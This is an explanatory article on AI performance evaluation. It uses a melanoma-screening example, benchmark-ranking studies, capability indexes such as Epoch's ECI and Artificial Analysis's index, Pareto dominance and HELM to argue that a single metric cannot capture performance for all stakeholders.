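# Why a single metric cannot capture an AI system's performance, and how evaluation can account for context and stakeholders

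## What it means to measure an AI system's performance

Performance evaluation measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does the job people want it for. Usually an evaluator runs the system on a set of test cases, compares its outputs with known answers or human judgements, and summarises the results as a number. Developers use these numbers to choose between versions of a model, and buyers use them to choose between products. Regulators look at them before a product goes on sale, and companies put them in advertisements. These groups do not all want the same thing from a system, so they can disagree about whether the same test results are acceptable. Skin-cancer detection, where AI products are already in clinical use, is one example.

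### Construct, metric and threshold

The construct is the property an evaluator wants to know about, such as usefulness, fairness or diagnostic skill. The metric is the rule that turns observations of the system into a number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines a metric as a mathematical function that quantifies some criterion of quality, and warns that practitioners who confuse the metric with the criterion can no longer ask whether one suits the other. For example, a developer who equates accuracy with quality will have trouble noticing when an accurate system is bad.

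Getting from a construct to a metric takes more choices than it seems to, and the final number depends on all of them. Suppose a company wants to know how much of its chatbot's output demeans social groups, an example that *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) works through with a scheme from the social sciences. "Demeaning" can mean many things, so the company first has to decide which groups count and settle on a definition tied to things it can observe, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease. It then has to write guidelines, choose annotators (sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, or cheaper crowdworkers) and set a rule for adding up what they find.

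Wallach and colleagues discuss the definition separately from the instruments, partly because people without technical training can join the debate about the definition. A member of one of the groups does not need to know how to build a classifier to object that the definition leaves out common slurs. A metric's construct validity is the degree to which it captures its construct. Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument that is valid for one purpose and population needs checking again before anyone uses it for another.

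Even with a valid metric, someone must decide whether the system is good enough by setting an acceptance threshold, the level the metric has to reach for a stated use. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year while everyone else relies on a general practitioner (GP) to spot a suspicious mole. If the hospital wants software to replace the dermatologists' checks, the software should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements the GP visits, a lower level may be enough, so a score that is too low for the first use could be acceptable for the second.

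### Model and system

It also matters whether the evaluator tests a model or a system. A model takes input and returns a prediction or a classification. A system includes the model, the other software, the interface and the people who act on the model's output.

PeopleLens, a Microsoft research device, shows how much a system's performance can differ from that of its component models. It runs on smart glasses for children born blind and uses spatial audio to tell the wearer who is nearby and where. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in images with a face-recognition algorithm that had earlier scored above 90% accuracy. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* reports that the combination recognised 10% of people in realistic footage, where they did not always face the camera. The drop had two causes, harder footage and a more complex system, and Microsoft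 does not separate their effects. Either way, nobody could have predicted the 10% from the scores of the two parts.

The team then used ten metrics and found two of them the most valuable. One was how long it took the wearer to hear a person's name after that person came into view, because the device was meant to let a child be the first to say hello. The other was the number of false identifications that lasted three or more video frames, since the system corrected isolated errors by itself. The importance of different errors changed again when people used the device. Missing a face mattered little, because the wearer could respond to the audio by looking up, which gave the camera a better view. Announcing people who had already left badly confused users.

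A system's performance can change while its model stays the same. Microsoft Research's *AI Models vs. AI Systems* describes Project Talia, in which a model predicted with 87% accuracy whether patients in an online therapy programme for depression and anxiety would improve. Research with the coaches who supported these patients found that listing the predictions for all of a coach's patients on one screen could be demotivating, because a coach who saw mostly bad forecasts might doubt their own competence. Placing each prediction in the individual patient's profile, beside the other clinical information, avoided this without changing the model's accuracy.

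### The basic metrics

The standard metrics come from the simplest kind of task, in which the system answers yes or no and the truth is also yes or no. Four outcomes are possible. A true positive (TP) is a real case that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is a real case that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy person whom the system correctly clears. The metrics are fractions built from these counts, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the definitions that medical statisticians use:

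- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the system catches. Doctors call it sensitivity.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy people whom the system clears.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real cases.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of all-clears that are right.

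Recall and precision are easy to mix up. Recall is the share of people with the disease whom the system flagged. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a patient with a positive result wants to know.

The F-score merges precision and recall. Its usual form, F1, is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

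A more general version has a dial, β, which gives recall more influence when it is above 1:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

True negatives appear nowhere in either formula, so the F-score gives no credit for correctly clearing the healthy.

Most models do not return a bare yes or no. They return a score, and somebody chooses a decision threshold above which the system raises an alarm. (This cut-off is a setting inside the system, whereas an acceptance threshold is a standard for judging it.) The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 − specificity, and the area under it has a simple meaning:

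AUROC = probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case

A model that cannot tell the two groups apart has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so it can stay high while the system becomes useless. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model with an AUROC of 0.91 that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below the level at which doctors advise advanced surgery. They conclude that no AUROC is high enough to establish that a model is useful.

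### One screening programme, three systems

A hypothetical programme screens 100,000 people for melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer, and 200 of them have it. That base rate is realistic. When doctors in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein examined the skin of 360,288 people in 2003 and 2004, they found 585 melanomas. *Skin cancer screening participation and impact on melanoma incidence in Germany* (Waldmann, Nolte and colleagues, 2012) reports the rates as 140 per 100,000 women and 221 per 100,000 men.

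The programme can choose among three systems. One outputs "no" for everybody. System A has 95% recall and 90% specificity, and System B has 60% recall and 99% specificity.

| | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 200 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| System A | 190 | 10 | 9,980 | 90.0% | 95% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
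| System B | 120 | 80 | 998 | 98.9% | 60% | 10.7% | 18.2% |

Rank the rows by accuracy and the useless system comes first, B second and A last. Rank them by recall and the order reverses exactly. The reason is visible if one writes accuracy another way:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × specificity

When only 0.2% of cases are melanoma, finding every melanoma instead of none raises accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy then depends almost entirely on specificity, the share of cases without melanoma that the system correctly clears. A system that never raises an alarm has perfect specificity and is therefore 99.8% accurate.

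The usual remedies for this defect do not settle the choice between A and B. F1 correctly ranks the always-"no" system last, but it also ranks B far ahead of A, because A's many false alarms reduce its precision to below 2%. Setting β to 2, which is meant to favour recall, still leaves B ahead, and A overtakes it only when β exceeds about 8.5. Few people asked to choose a value for β would guess that, which supports the criticism by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that β is hard to connect to any judgement about what matters. The AUROC may not separate A and B at all, since as far as the table shows, they could be one model with two different cut-offs and therefore have the same AUROC.

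A's very low precision is due more to the population than to the software. At the recommended cut-off, the ovarian-tumour model also detects 95% of the cancers, and its specificity, at 64%, is much worse than A's. Yet 72% of its alarms are correct, because nearly half of the women in the study had a malignant tumour.

Real products can match System A's recall, though its specificity is optimistic. In 2025 NICE, which advises the health service in England on new treatments and devices, examined DERM, a British AI product that assesses photographs of skin lesions in patients whom GPs have already referred. The manufacturer's data from clinics showed 95% recall for melanoma. Specificity for skin cancers of all kinds ranged from 42% to about 73%, depending on the study and setting. With a specificity of 73%, System A would raise nearly 27,000 false alarms in the imagined programme.

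### Who reads which column

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses, oversees or is affected by a system. Five stakeholders have an obvious interest in the melanoma table.

Patients look first at how many melanomas a system misses. Lay members of the NICE committee worried most about misdiagnosis, since a missed or late diagnosis of skin cancer can kill. But patients care about false alarms too. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 1,018 people in Britain to choose between imaginary screening programmes for an unspecified cancer. Deaths prevented counted for most, at a little over 40% of the weight in people's choices, while false positives and false negatives each accounted for between a fifth and a quarter. Patients also don't all share the same priorities. About two-thirds of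 respondents wanted screening almost whatever its harms, while roughly a quarter weighed harms against benefits.

False alarms are the pressing concern for the dermatology clinic, because each one takes up an appointment and perhaps a biopsy. Some of the health professionals NICE heard from feared that DERM would label low-risk lesions as high-risk. *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population* (Sangers, Wakkee and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 33 Dutch dermatologists and GPs, in which one dermatologist expected "a lot more care and not necessarily better care". The doctors also feared missed cancers. They agreed that an app should be highly accurate and tested by someone other than its maker, but they did not agree on how accurate it had to be.

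An insurer pays for both true and false alarms, so it weighs the melanomas found against the false alarms. In 2019, one Dutch insurer offered a skin-cancer app free to 2.2 million adults. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared 18,960 people who used the app with 56,880 similar people who did not. Over a year, 6.0% of users had an insurance claim for a cancerous or precancerous lesion, compared with 4.6% of non-users, while 5.9% of users and 1.7% of non-users had a claim for harmless moles or growths. Each additional cancer or precancer cost €2,567 to find, of which €1,843 was spent on harmless lesions. People who download such an app may already worry more about their skin, so the app may not account for the whole difference. In the imagined programme, switching from B to A finds 70 more melanomas but adds 8,982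 false alarms. Whether to switch depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable to find one more melanoma.

The developer needs a figure for comparing versions of a product and comparing it with its rivals. Accuracy is the traditional choice, and it is also useful in marketing. The Associated Press story *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) was about DERM, and the full headline specified accuracy "in ruling out cancer". Health Tech World's *AI shown to outperform human experts for skin cancer detection* (2024) gives the same figure for DERM's negative predictive value, against 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. This is a respectable result, because about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in Britain turn out to be cancer, so a system that always answered "no" would reach only 94% among those patients. In the imagined programme,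 where cancer is rarer, the always-"no" system would also reach 99.8%. A reader who does not know which metric the headline number is, or which patients it comes from, therefore cannot tell it from a worthless one.

A regulator can't rely on any single column of the table, because it has to decide whether the figures together are acceptable for the stated use. EU law requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" in high-risk systems but doesn't specify a number. The regulator also needs to know whether the figures hold for everyone, which the table doesn't show. NICE noted that one of the main DERM studies included no people with black skin and another only 1%. Its committee recommended that a health professional also review the software's assessments of people with black or brown skin until more data are available.

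All five could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about how to use them. One view is that a single well-chosen number is useful and often sufficient, because people have to compare systems and choose. Another is that evaluators should report several measures separately, because combining them hides errors that matter to someone. A third is that before evaluators choose one metric or several, the people concerned must define what good performance means in the particular deployment.

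## The case for a single number

A hospital that runs one screening programme has to choose one system for it, which means ranking that system above the alternatives. The case for a single number starts from this need for a ranking. It also draws on findings about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare systems. The ranking of models on one benchmark often carries over to another, and models that score well on one tend to score well on most.

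### Every choice implies a trade-off

In the melanoma programme, System A raises about 128 more false alarms than System B for each extra melanoma it finds. A hospital that chooses A is accepting that price and a hospital that chooses B is refusing it, whether or not anyone there has done the division. Suppose the hospital states the largest number of false alarms it would accept to find one more melanoma, and calls it k. It then has a single score for every system:

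score = melanomas found − (false alarms / k)

When k is 100, B beats A by 110 to 90, but when k is 200, A beats B by 140 to 115. The always-"no" system scores 0, so it wins only if k is below about 8, which would mean the hospital thought neither system was worth its false alarms. A committee that looks over the whole table and votes is also taking a position on k, but nobody can check or object to that position, and it may change between meetings.

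The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that the same thing is possible for a very wide range of choices. Debreu's representation theorem is about a person comparing options, which could be AI systems described by lists of metrics. It has three main conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Consistency, which mathematicians call transitivity: a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
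- Continuity: if the person strictly prefers A to B, a small enough change to either option does not reverse the preference.

If the person's preferences meet all three conditions, there is a utility function u that gives each option a number, with u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the person finds A at least as good as B. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) describes finding such conditions as the central problem of mathematical decision theory.

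Continuity is the condition that people concerned with safety are most likely to reject. A clinic might rank systems by recall and use false alarms only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* calls such preferences lexicographic, because they give one good absolute priority over another, and notes that Debreu showed no standard utility function can represent them. If recall can take any value between 0 and 1, a utility function would have to give each value a separate interval on the number line, to leave room for every possible rate of false alarms. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible values of recall than there are fractions, so the intervals can't all fit.

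This problem goes away in real programmes, though, because they screen a finite number of people. The imagined programme can produce at most 99,800 false alarms, so the clinic could use the score 100,000 × melanomas found − false alarms and get exactly the ranking it wanted. A clinic that refuses to trade missed cancers against false alarms can therefore still use a single number, with a very large k.

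Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. A more serious gap is that Debreu's theorem starts from one set of preferences and does not specify whose they are. The British survey of cancer screening found groups with quite different priorities. Each group could have a valid utility function, with a very different k, and the theorem gives no rule for merging these functions.

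### Rankings that carry over

A research field has to make choices too, since thousands of people working on different models need to know whose ideas to build on. Machine learning researchers settled on a simple procedure. They split their data into a training set and a test set, let everyone use the training set however they like, and rank the resulting models on the test set. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends the results in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks, including that developers game them and that the scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". But benchmarks worked in practice.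 ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, guided the improvement of image models for nearly a decade, and the competing teams did not have to agree on a theory of vision.

Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks are good at ranking models but bad at measuring their performance. *ImageNot* (2024), which he co-wrote, tests this with a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs drastically in other respects. When the main model designs of the ImageNet years were trained from scratch on the new data, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by a similar amount. But accuracy typically drops sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

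This result suggests that a benchmark can help a hospital find the best system on the market, but a published recall of 95% does not guarantee that the system will reach a 95% acceptance threshold in the hospital's own clinic.

Language models have made rankings less dependable. Models competing on ImageNet trained on the same data, but each language model trains on its own large and often secret collection of text, which may contain material much like the test. A weaker model can rank higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same preparation. They used 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. Before testing a model on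 a benchmark, they fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on that benchmark's training data. They compared the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models with the original 61 tested without fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings get 1 and unrelated ones get about 0. Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs in the same order. With it, the average was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, so disagreements fell by half. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had looked like an outlier, with an average τ of 0.23 against the rest, but this rose to 0.74. Agreement between the benchmarks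 and rankings by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, also rose, from 0.48 to 0.74.

These results are good evidence against the common advice that a buyer should ignore general rankings and pick the benchmark closest to the job. Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmarks meant to test the same skill give contradictory rankings when some models have been better prepared than others. In mathematics, the average τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84 after the extra training. Even the closest benchmark won't match a real job exactly, so the buyer has to generalise either way.

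The study gets this agreement by measuring how well a model can perform after further training, but many buyers use a model as it comes. Zhang and colleagues call what they measure "potential" and recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. They also studied fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and used mostly multiple-choice questions. Some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks come without practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that needs no such data and brings rankings into similar agreement.

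Even a ranking that carries over can be finer than the evidence supports. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) finds that neighbouring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether AI agents can fix faults in real software, differ by less than the errors in the tests. Hu attributes much of this to pass/fail scoring, which discards information. Models that had tied on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests ignored when they ran its tasks again. Hu proposes a better number that gives graded credit for each task, but keeps cost on a separate axis.

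Hardt also worries about leaderboards that merge many tasks into one ranking. Each task ranks the models much as a voter ranks candidates, and Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect way of combining such rankings. Adding weak models, for example, can change the order of the strongest ones.

### One ability behind many scores

Benchmarks measure the same thing to a surprising extent, which makes merging them less of a problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings that different benchmarks produce and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, so a model's rank in coding is a fair guide to its rank in mathematics. Part of the correlation arises because some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart, and a 2025 model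 will beat a 2019 model at almost any task.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this pattern to give each model one number. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assigns every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

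This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score climbs towards 100% and then flattens. The slope determines how fast the score climbs. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level more sharply, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

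Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. Two models can be compared without having any tests in common, as long as other models connect them through shared tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score, yet the single capability number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also predicted reasonably well a measure outside the benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the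 logarithm of this length, compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark.

A scale that covers a wide range of ability can answer questions that no single benchmark could. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two recent models would both get nearly everything right on an easy one. Epoch AI used the ECI to work out that GPT-4 led the field for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months.

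Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation. The second was only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Later components looked like noise. Epoch AI's newer *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude's advantage in software has lasted, while its gap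 in mathematics may be closing.

Zhang and colleagues found a stronger first component in their own collection of models and benchmarks. It explained 70% of the variation before the extra training and 86% after it. The increase suggests that some apparent specialisation is unequal preparation.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become outstanding at mathematics. In a contingent world, a high score on the index is a poor guide to any ability that customers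 haven't asked for.

### An index with chosen weights

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index produces a single number more directly, using a weight set in advance for each test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories. The table's last column gives one model's scores, those of Mistral Large 4, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka recorded them for version 5.0.

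| Category | Weight | Evaluations and their share of the index | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | 40.6 |
| Coding | 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | 18.9 |
| Science | 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | 13.0 |
| General | 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | 31.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 26.0 |

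The total of 26.0 depends heavily on the equal weights. A consultancy that gave knowledge work 70% and the other categories 10% each would score the same model at about 35, and a laboratory that gave science 70% would score it at about 18. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* addresses this with separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, weighted by how often each capability comes up in the work.

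The evaluations also contain value judgements. In AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations, or confident false answers, counts for 5%. One extra percentage point of accuracy therefore raises the index as much as a two-point cut in the hallucination rate. A law firm might well want the opposite weighting, but it can at least see the weights and disagree with them, just as the hospital could when k was stated.

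The index also gives some support to Hardt's view that rankings are more stable than scores. In August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. Claude Opus 5 remained first with a score of 63, but that score comes from an older version of the index and is not comparable with those in the table.

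### One metric to maximise, minimum levels for the rest

Engineering teams often want a single number without having to decide how much each quality is worth relative to the others. Er's *What are some internal and external considerations when selecting evaluation metrics?* gives the usual advice. The team picks one optimising metric, which it tries to push as high as possible. Everything else becomes a satisficing metric, which only has to be good enough, and the team agrees on the minimum levels with its stakeholders. Er's examples of satisficing metrics are running time, training time and memory use.

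Er starts with two classifiers, one with 95% precision and 90% recall and the other with 98% precision and 85% recall. Neither is plainly better. The first has the higher F1 score, 92.4% against 91.0%, so a team that has agreed on F1 can choose it. Including running time in the score is harder. Er mentions a formula, accuracy minus half the runtime, but someone then has to justify the weight of one half. It is easier to ask users how long they are willing to wait, rule out anything slower, and choose the most accurate remaining system.

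The same approach works for melanoma, with recall and false alarms in place of accuracy and speed. If the clinic can handle at most 5,000 false alarms and wants the highest recall within that limit, it chooses System B. If patients' representatives insist on at least 90% recall and the clinic then minimises false alarms, it chooses System A. If both limits apply, no system in the table qualifies, and the programme has to add staff, find a better system or negotiate a compromise.

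Minimum levels are easier to discuss than weights because they refer to things people know about, such as the number of appointments in a week. They are also crude. A system with 89.9% recall fails a 90% requirement even if it raises half as many false alarms as one that passes, and a system that passes gets no credit for exceeding the minimum. Artificial Analysis uses a version of this idea in its index. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks across several business applications, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, however much of the work it completed.

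### Qualities that no benchmark tests

The common factor that Epoch and Zhang and colleagues found comes from tests that people chose to build, and nearly all of these measure whether a model can complete a task or give a right answer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their capability score leaves out speed and price, that its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general often lack realism. Microsoft's researchers could not have learned from correlations among such tests that PeopleLens would confuse its users by announcing people who had already left.

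A defender of the single number can reply that ten metrics can omit a quality just as one can, and that the remedy in both cases is to measure the missing quality and add it. Epoch suggests a related test of its own index, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual and see whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they don't know what would be unusual for them. Building good tests is hard in any case, and Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

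The reply works only for some single numbers. Epoch AI gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal about general capability. Suppose someone added a sound test of whether a system treats patients with dark skin as well as patients with light skin, and the results were unrelated to the models' capability. The fitting procedure would give the test a shallow slope or a large allowance for noise, so the test would barely affect any model's ECI. That is reasonable for an index of general capability, but a hospital that chose its software by such an index would be ignoring the test. When a score's weights are chosen, as in the Artificial Analysis index or the hospital's own formula, its makers can give the test as much influence as they want. They would have to decide how much unequal treatment matters compared with missed melanomas and false alarms, and the correlations between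 benchmarks would not help them decide.

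## The case for reporting several measures separately

An evaluator who doesn't know how to weigh unequal treatment against missed melanomas can publish the two figures separately. The main argument for this is that a summary score loses information. Very different systems can get the same score, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which quality a developer gave up to improve another.

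### What an average hides

Suppose an evaluator tests two chatbots, C and D, on accuracy and on robustness to typing errors. C scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.50 on robustness, while D scores 0.68 on both. Which chatbot ranks higher depends on how the evaluator combines the scores.

| Way of combining | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.68 | C |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.68 | D |
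| Weighted mean, accuracy 60% | 0.74 | 0.68 | C |
| Weighted mean, accuracy 30% | 0.62 | 0.68 | D |

The arithmetic mean treats a point of accuracy as worth exactly a point of robustness. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, penalises imbalance: for a chatbot with C's scores, one more point of robustness is worth about 1.8 points of accuracy. Neither exchange rate is more neutral than the other. A weighted mean at least makes the evaluator choose the rate openly. If w is the weight on accuracy, C wins when

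0.90w + 0.50(1 − w) > 0.68

which is true when w is above 0.45.

The average can also stay the same while the system changes a great deal. A chatbot that scores 0.70 on both qualities has the same arithmetic mean as C. If an update turned that chatbot into C, the mean would not change, but the failure rate on mistyped questions would rise from 30% to 50%, which people who type badly or write in a second language would notice.

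Evaluators can keep the information by publishing the raw counts. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) look at language models that screen papers for systematic reviews, which try to collect all the research on a question. They recommend reporting all four counts of true and false positives and negatives, and paying most attention to lost evidence, the relevant papers that a model wrongly discards. A reader can use the four counts to calculate accuracy, recall, precision, F1 or the hospital's score for any value of k, but can't recover the counts from F1 alone. Madeyski and colleagues also recommend a single score that weights errors by how serious they are, so evaluators can publish both the counts and a summary.

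### Comparing systems without weights

There is one way to rank systems on several metrics without deciding how much each metric matters. One system Pareto-dominates another, in a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In symbols, with higher scores being better, x dominates y if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every metric i, and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one metric j

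Every weighted average with positive weights then puts x ahead, because the difference between the two averages is a sum with no negative terms and at least one positive term. Stakeholders with different priorities would still agree on x, as long as these metrics are all they care about.

Dominance is useful for discarding candidates, but it can't choose a product on its own. If somebody offered the melanoma programme a system with 94% recall and 89% specificity, the programme could reject it, since System A is better on both. But dominance doesn't rank A against B, because A has the higher recall and B the higher specificity. It also doesn't rule out the system that always answers "no". That system detects no cancers, but neither A nor B can match its perfect specificity.

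Adding metrics makes the problem worse. Each new metric can break an existing ranking and, exact ties aside, can't create one. If m metrics were unrelated to each other, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other would be

2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 1 / 2ᵐ⁻¹

If metrics are unrelated, the chance that one model in a pair beats the other on all of them is 50% for two metrics but about 1.6% for seven. Thirty models form 435 pairs, so requiring a win on all seven metrics would rank only about seven pairs. Real metrics usually rank more pairs because they are correlated. Before the extra training, two benchmarks in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average, so requiring a win on both would leave about a quarter of the pairs unranked. The common factor that supports using a single number therefore also makes it easier to compare models without one, though mainly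 in cases where the choice was already easy.

### From leaderboards to HELM

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 language processing papers published between 1981 and 2024 and sorted the papers' complaints about evaluation into 22 types. One complaint, which they credit to a 2016 paper, is that an aggregate score can hide complementary strengths, as when one system succeeds on the cases where another fails. They also found that some of the complaints have become less visible over time, and that many are missing from the checklists institutions use for research papers.

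*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020), an influential paper, uses economics to compare leaderboards with the people who use models. It treats a leaderboard as a customer that cares only about a model's rank, and describes three ways this customer differs from real users. Any gain in accuracy can help a user, but it counts on a leaderboard only if the model overtakes another. Suppose the simplest model for a task gets 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best model 92%. Some users would be happy with a small, fast model that gets 85%, but the leaderboard gives developers no reason to build it. Most leaderboards also ignore how much computing and energy a prediction takes and how long users wait for it. And they give no extra credit to a model that holds up on unfamiliar data or works equally well for all groups.

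The evidence that leaderboards do harm is mixed, at least on cost. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that developers have built cheaper models without help from leaderboards, because customers wanted them. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the original and keeps 97% of its measured language understanding. Customer demand may do less to improve fairness, since the people an unfair model harms are often not the ones paying for it.

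In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) compared how researchers evaluate models with what people who use them in real applications need to know. They identified six assumptions that must all hold for it to be safe to ignore the gaps between the two. One is consequentialism, roughly the idea that only a system's results matter, and others concern the test data. Hutchinson and colleagues also contrasted machine learning with software testing, a more mature engineering practice that they think evaluators could learn from.

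Later that year, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tried to put separate reporting into practice on a large scale. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, presented HELM, which tested 30 language models from 12 organisations in 16 core scenarios. A scenario combines a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. The team had seven kinds of metric:

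- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness, the worst accuracy when the team altered the inputs, for example by adding typos
- fairness, measured in a similar way with changes such as a switch of dialect
- bias, such as stereotyped associations in the model's text
- toxicity, or offensive output
- efficiency

Earlier benchmarks often tested qualities such as toxicity on separate datasets. HELM measured them in the same scenarios as accuracy, so that any trade-offs with accuracy would show up. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric.

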